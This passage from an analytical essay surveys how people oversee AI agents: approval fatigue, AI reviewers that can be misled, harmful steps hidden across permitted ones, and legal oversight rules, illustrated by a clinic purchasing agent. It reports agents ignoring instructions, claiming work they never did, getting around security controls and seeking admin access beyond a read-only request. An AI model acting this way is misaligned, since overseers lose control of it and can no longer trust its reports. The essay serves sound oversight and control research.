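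Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much more pessimistic about how people use agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that the design of current agents hinders oversight, and that long use of AI systems erodes the skills overseers need. On this view, someone who has stopped approving actions after 750 sessions may have gained confidence while losing the ability to spot a mistake. Older experiments on operators offer some support for this worry, though their results conflict on experienced workers.

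Anthropic's figures show how often people stepped in, not how often they should have, so they can't settle the matter. The reasons for interrupting add little support to Anthropic's case, because most concern getting the work done. Only the complaint that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much might include cases where someone stopped a harmful action. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely the users watched.

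Intervention also has to come in time to prevent or undo the harm. A programmer who sees a bad edit can reverse it, but a manager who sees the agent send the clinics' price list to another company is too late. Anthropic's reading is reasonable for reversible choices about how to do a task, as long as someone is actually watching, but irreversible actions need approval beforehand.

At the 0.8% rate, a purchasing agent that took 1,000 actions a month would take eight irreversible ones, and the manager could look carefully at all eight. A purchasing agent's share of irreversible actions is probably higher than a coding agent's, since it deals with other companies all day, but even 50 a month would be manageable.

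Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of execution decisions (how to do it).

That division is close to the one between strategic and tactical decisions, and people seem to have settled on it without a rule. But Anthropic classifies both choosing an approach and deciding what counts as done as planning, so the 30% of planning that Claude did may be largely about how to do the work. The sessions where Claude did most of the planning deserve the most attention. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the person made over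 80% of the execution decisions, so people had fewer natural points to step in when Claude was deciding more.

### Approval fatigue

Approval works only if the approver is paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

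Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no code of their own to lose, so people at work may refuse more dangerous commands, but that doesn't explain the decline.

Other studies find the same pattern by different methods. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, it might show a short command but not the contents of the script that the command ran.

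Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In addition, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. These answers are self-reported and probably make the respondents sound more careful than they are.

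Fatigue changes the case for adding approvals. Let *a* be the chance that the approver catches a wrong decision, *p* the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* the loss that would follow before a later review found it, and *c* the cost of the approval. Approval pays when:

*a·p·L > c*

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong disinfectant, that mistake would lose €4,000, and each approval costs €50. Approval is then worth its cost only if the approver catches more than 12.5% of mistakes. An approver who catches 17%, as the testers did early on, prevents an average loss of €68. One who catches 5%, as they did later, prevents only €20, which is less than the approval costs. For a glove order with a 2% chance of a €100 mistake, even a perfect approver would prevent an average loss of only €2.

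The nurse and the manager could have much higher rates than testers clicking through commands. But *a* depends on how many other requests the same person has to answer. If the manager signs fifty glove orders in the morning, the chain wastes money on those approvals and gets a worse decision about the outside helper in the afternoon.

### Handing approval to another AI

Developers have responded by removing people from most approvals. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares research proposals with five commercial agents and finds that the only alternative to constant approval requests was often an AI reviewer that users could barely control.

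A sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can work without touching anything outside, removes many requests before a reviewer is needed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. OpenAI combines a sandbox with a second AI agent that reviews whatever has to leave it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

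1. 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
2. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
3. After four of the refusals, the coding agent found a safer way to continue.
4. The other three went to a person.

A person who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to think about each. The automated reviewer can still be wrong. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most of its testers had missed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of those commands would still have gone through. Anthropic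 itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Both companies tested products they were promoting, and the tests mostly concerned visible dangers such as deleting data or leaking secrets. An AI reviewer can also notice when one action doesn't match a request. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer stopped it. But even a tireless reviewer can miss a gradual change of goal if it looks at actions one by one, as a manager can.

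People seem to pay more attention when they're asked about the work as a whole. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Some of those rejections may only be changes of mind, and people may treat a plan as a draft. The difference is still a reason for the clinic chain to review the agent's monthly plan as well as its orders.

### What the approver sees, and when

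An approver also needs the right information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only the totals from invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

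The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four types of request.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
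| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information, though they took about twice as long. Whether the added sentence helped is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. A manager's signature on an order would therefore be a better check if the manager could also see the chain's original instruction and how many days of stock each clinic has left.

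The agent's earlier choices can also narrow what the approver sees. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) describes a procurement director who approves a supplier from a list that an AI system has already ranked and filtered. The same could happen to the nurse unless the agent also lists the disinfectants it ruled out.

Another idea is to have people set permissions in advance, when they aren't in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. These included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

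People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the extra ones. When an AI reviewer referred only the doubtful actions to them, people blocked 53.9%. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked the fewest, about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two thirds of the extra actions when the agent asked. The agent asked 29 people in this group about the permanent deletion, and 17 allowed it.

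Yan assigned some people to the third group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Some people may also have thought a lounge pass was a good idea, and nobody lost a real timesheet. But the result is a reason not to treat "ask first" as a decision about what the agent may do. If the chain never wants its agent to share price lists, it should choose "never" and have the software enforce it. If it wants to be asked, it should name someone with the time and knowledge to refuse.

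### The failures people don't notice

Monitoring and review have a different weakness, which is that the person has to notice the problem without a request to prompt them. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to find cases where an agent did a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described such failures, with 6,623 instances in all, and the researchers sorted these into 23 kinds.

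The most common problem, at 15.4% of instances, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of instances, departed from the agreed plan in 11.5%, and reported actions they hadn't taken in 10.3%. They took a consequential step without asking in 4.2% and asked needless questions in only 1.2%. The departures from agreed plans matter for the clinic chain because approving a monthly plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

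These shares describe what people chose to post, mostly about coding, not how often each failure happens. In a second study, the researchers showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, and each user rated five kinds of failure. How often users had met a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Only about half could describe a specific failure when asked to recall one at the start.

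The users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the 23 kinds. Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included getting around security controls, acting without asking, and reporting work the agent hadn't done. Each kind had only 14 to 17 ratings, and many came from people who were imagining the failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice and less serious than people who only thought it plausible did. People may be more afraid of what they can't see, and they can't report having experienced a failure they never noticed.

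If the pattern is real, it weakens the case for relying on people to step in, since they would be least likely to do so when it mattered most. Mittal and colleagues suggest ways to make failures easier to see. Before starting work, the agent should show how it understands the task and, for consequential tasks, preview the whole job. While it works, the display should group actions by the goal they serve instead of listing them in order. Afterwards, people should get evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots, as well as the agent's own report.

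For the purchasing agent's spending priority, this would mean oversight at all three points. At the start of the month, the agent would state that keeping shelves full takes priority over keeping spending low, and the manager would confirm it. During the month, a display would show each clinic's remaining days of stock beside the orders meant to replenish it. At the end of the month, the manager would select the orders where the cheaper supplier was slower and compare the agent's choices with the previous month's, using the nurses' own stock counts.

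## Where laws and official guidance set the requirement

The clinic chain can choose which of its agent's purchases need a signature, but the law requires human oversight for some AI systems. Under the main official texts, whether that duty applies depends on what people use a system for, whom a decision affects, or what kind of action the machine takes. None of them uses a change of goal as the trigger. In driving law, the duty can pass from one party to another when the car gives a signal.

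### Article 14 and the list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system's use usually determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III lists fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and the Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act exempts some systems within the listed fields, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task.

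The duty itself is in Article 14. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate:

1. understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
2. stay aware that people tend to trust such systems too readily, which is known as automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
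4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

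Under Article 14, autonomy affects only how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so an agent that plans its own work needs closer oversight than a simple scoring program used for the same purpose. Article 14 requires nothing for either outside the high-risk class.

Article 14 also does not generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. A person who watches the system and can stop it may be enough. This arrangement is weak because people who can refuse an action often don't, as Anthropic's test with a dangerous command showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to automation bias. It also finds that the duty to make overseers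 aware of the bias is hard to enforce.

Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force six days earlier. That regulation moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards before they have to comply.

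The purchasing agent would stay outside Article 14 even then, since buying medical supplies isn't a use listed in Annex III. It would fall under Article 14 if the chain had it rank nurses by how many gloves they waste, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the provider's duties.

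So a change of purpose matters under the Act, but the Act is written for changes made by people. It defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends. If the agent began ranking nurses on its own initiative, the intended purpose would arguably still be purchasing, and it isn't clear when the new duties would begin.

### Article 22 and the effect on a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

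Such decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human may therefore become involved only after the machine has decided. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments, but kept the same condition for when the rule applies.

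A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human signs it. European data protection authorities expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real as well as formal authority.

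The technology hardly matters for this test. A three-line formula that refuses loans falls under Article 22, while an agent that rewrites a clinic chain's purchasing priorities normally doesn't, because it doesn't make decisions about particular people.

Article 22 could still cover the purchasing agent's most routine choice, the one between the two syringe suppliers. Suppose one supplier is a sole trader, whom the GDPR protects as an individual, and he earns most of his income from the clinics. Losing one week's order probably wouldn't affect him significantly enough for the article to apply. But if the agent drops him permanently because of his delivery record, he could reasonably argue that it does.

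### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to a list of decisions that need a person. IMDA is Singapore's regulator for communications and media, and the framework is voluntary guidance. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints for human approval, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or law
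- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

The disinfectant falls under the first kind, at least if the agent would otherwise make the final decision on a product that protects patients. Glove orders are harder to classify. If every payment counts as irreversible, the manager has to approve even a €40 box of gloves, but elsewhere the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The second reading is more sensible because people quickly stop reading requests, and the chain would have to choose the amount.

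IMDA also gives autonomy a supporting role. It treats autonomy as a factor in how likely errors are, with more autonomy making them more likely, and reversibility as a factor in how much harm they do. Both are part of the assessment an organisation makes before deploying an agent, but a high level of autonomy is not itself a checkpoint.

IMDA makes an organisation's leaders responsible for setting high-level goals for the use of agents. The January version has no checkpoint for an agent that departs from those goals, though adding one would have been a small change. Its check for unusual behaviour might catch a sudden change but could miss a gradual one.

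IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short and contextual, without long logs or raw data. That advice needs some care, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made better decisions when they saw more than a short description. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that an updated version of the framework, with the same four-part structure, appeared in May 2026 after feedback from over 60 organisations.

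### American guidance on agents

In the US, much of NIST's 2026 work on agents addresses the narrower problem of establishing who an agent is and what it may do. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks industry questions such as how a company might identify the agents on its systems in its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In August, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. This would help the clinic chain trace an order to a particular agent and manager, but it doesn't settle which orders the manager should see first.

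In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which deals more directly with agents that overstep. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents.

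The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. These limits either define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

By this definition, the purchasing agent could cause a control incident by putting low spending ahead of keeping shelves stocked. Nobody told it to do that, and the mandate at least implies that clinics shouldn't run out of supplies to save money. Whether the change is "significant" would depend on how far stocks fell. If the agent bought twice as many gloves because of instructions hidden on a supplier's web page, that would be an attack, not a control incident, even though the manager would see the same kind of unexplained order in both cases.

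This is the closest any of these texts comes to covering a change of goal. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to and reporting such incidents, but they don't set a point at which the agent must stop and ask. The definition of an agent also assumes that it acts "in service of a specified goal", so someone has to have specified the goal well enough for others to recognise when the agent departs from it.

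### The moment a driver becomes answerable

Driving law has a precise trigger for returning control to a human. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane and distance without the driver's help. When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", much like the "request to intervene" in SAE International's standard.

The regulation then requires the car to keep driving and to make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning this manoeuvre, but it can begin sooner after a severe failure. The car also records the demand so investigators can establish who was supposed to be driving.

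Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system looks for signs of attention such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Article 14 has no comparable test of whether an overseer is awake. Such a test would matter if the overseer were a purchasing manager on call at two in the morning.

The regulation applies to manufacturers, while national law sets the driver's duties. In Germany, a driver may turn their attention away from the road but must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when circumstances make it obvious that they need to.

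The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by specifying when the person in the driving seat stops being answerable for the driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence because of how the car drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car behaves. The immunity ends when the person takes control, or when the time allowed by a transition demand (the car's request that they take over) runs out. It doesn't cover insurance or parking offences, for example. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

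The handover works legally because it has a recorded signal, a deadline and a default if nobody responds. The clinic chain could include all three when its agent asks a question. For example, the agent could send the nurse a question about a disinfectant and, if the nurse doesn't reply within four hours, buy one day's supply of a product the nurse has already approved.

The duty that shifts covers only how the car drives. A passenger who chooses a new destination doesn't become responsible for the driving. SAE International likewise leaves the choice of destination out of its levels of driving automation. Unlike a failing sensor, a change of goal also produces no signal of its own.

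### The five decisions under each text

| Text | What triggers the duty | Status in December 2026 | The purchasing agent's decisions it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A listed use or regulated product | Adopted, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a serious effect on a person | In force | The supplier, if dropping one seriously affects a sole trader |
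| Singapore's framework | The type of action | Voluntary | The disinfectant; the outside helper, because it receives the chain's data; glove and syringe orders above a set amount |
| US incident practices | Significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits | Voluntary | The spending priority; the outside helper, if the mandate rules it out |
| UN Regulation 157 | A transition demand from the car | In force | None |
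| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A self-driving feature being on, and the end of the time allowed for taking over | Partly in force | None |

In December 2026, Article 22 is the only binding text in the table that could apply to the agent, and it would cover a tactical decision. The strategic decision to put low spending ahead of full shelves appears only in voluntary guidance on what to do after an agent has overstepped.

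Other official and proposed schemes don't fill the gap. ISO/IEC defines autonomy partly by a system's ability to change its goal, but the definition imposes no duty. EASA's levels grade how much authority a system has over tasks, and autonomy certificates are still only a proposal. Under the AI Act, autonomy is one criterion for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer.

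I think the main reason is practical. An inspector can check in advance whether a system screens job applicants, and can find a payment in a bank record, but a change of goal is much harder to see from outside. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to record each agent's goal and who approved any change to it. Inspectors could check the record even if they couldn't detect an unrecorded change.

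### Keeping humans in control

On 30 November 2026 the UK's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an agreement that Britain hopes to reach during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The guardrails are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

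Only the first guardrail bears on an agent's decisions, and it gives the clinic chain little guidance. A manager who reads the orders every Friday can notice a problem and step in, but perhaps a week late. Requiring the manager to sign every order gives them more formal control, but they may stop reading the orders. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the principle may have been meant for much larger decisions than buying disinfectant. To apply it to decisions of either size, someone has to list the ones that people must make themselves and state whether people must approve them beforehand or only be able to reverse them.

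The Prime Minister's statement contains no such list. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these could include one.

Parts of a list of decisions that need human approval already exist. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Singapore's checkpoints cover everyday business. If a G20 agreement only combined these three, the purchasing agent would need a person's approval for the disinfectant but could still decide on its own that saving money matters more than keeping twelve clinics supplied.
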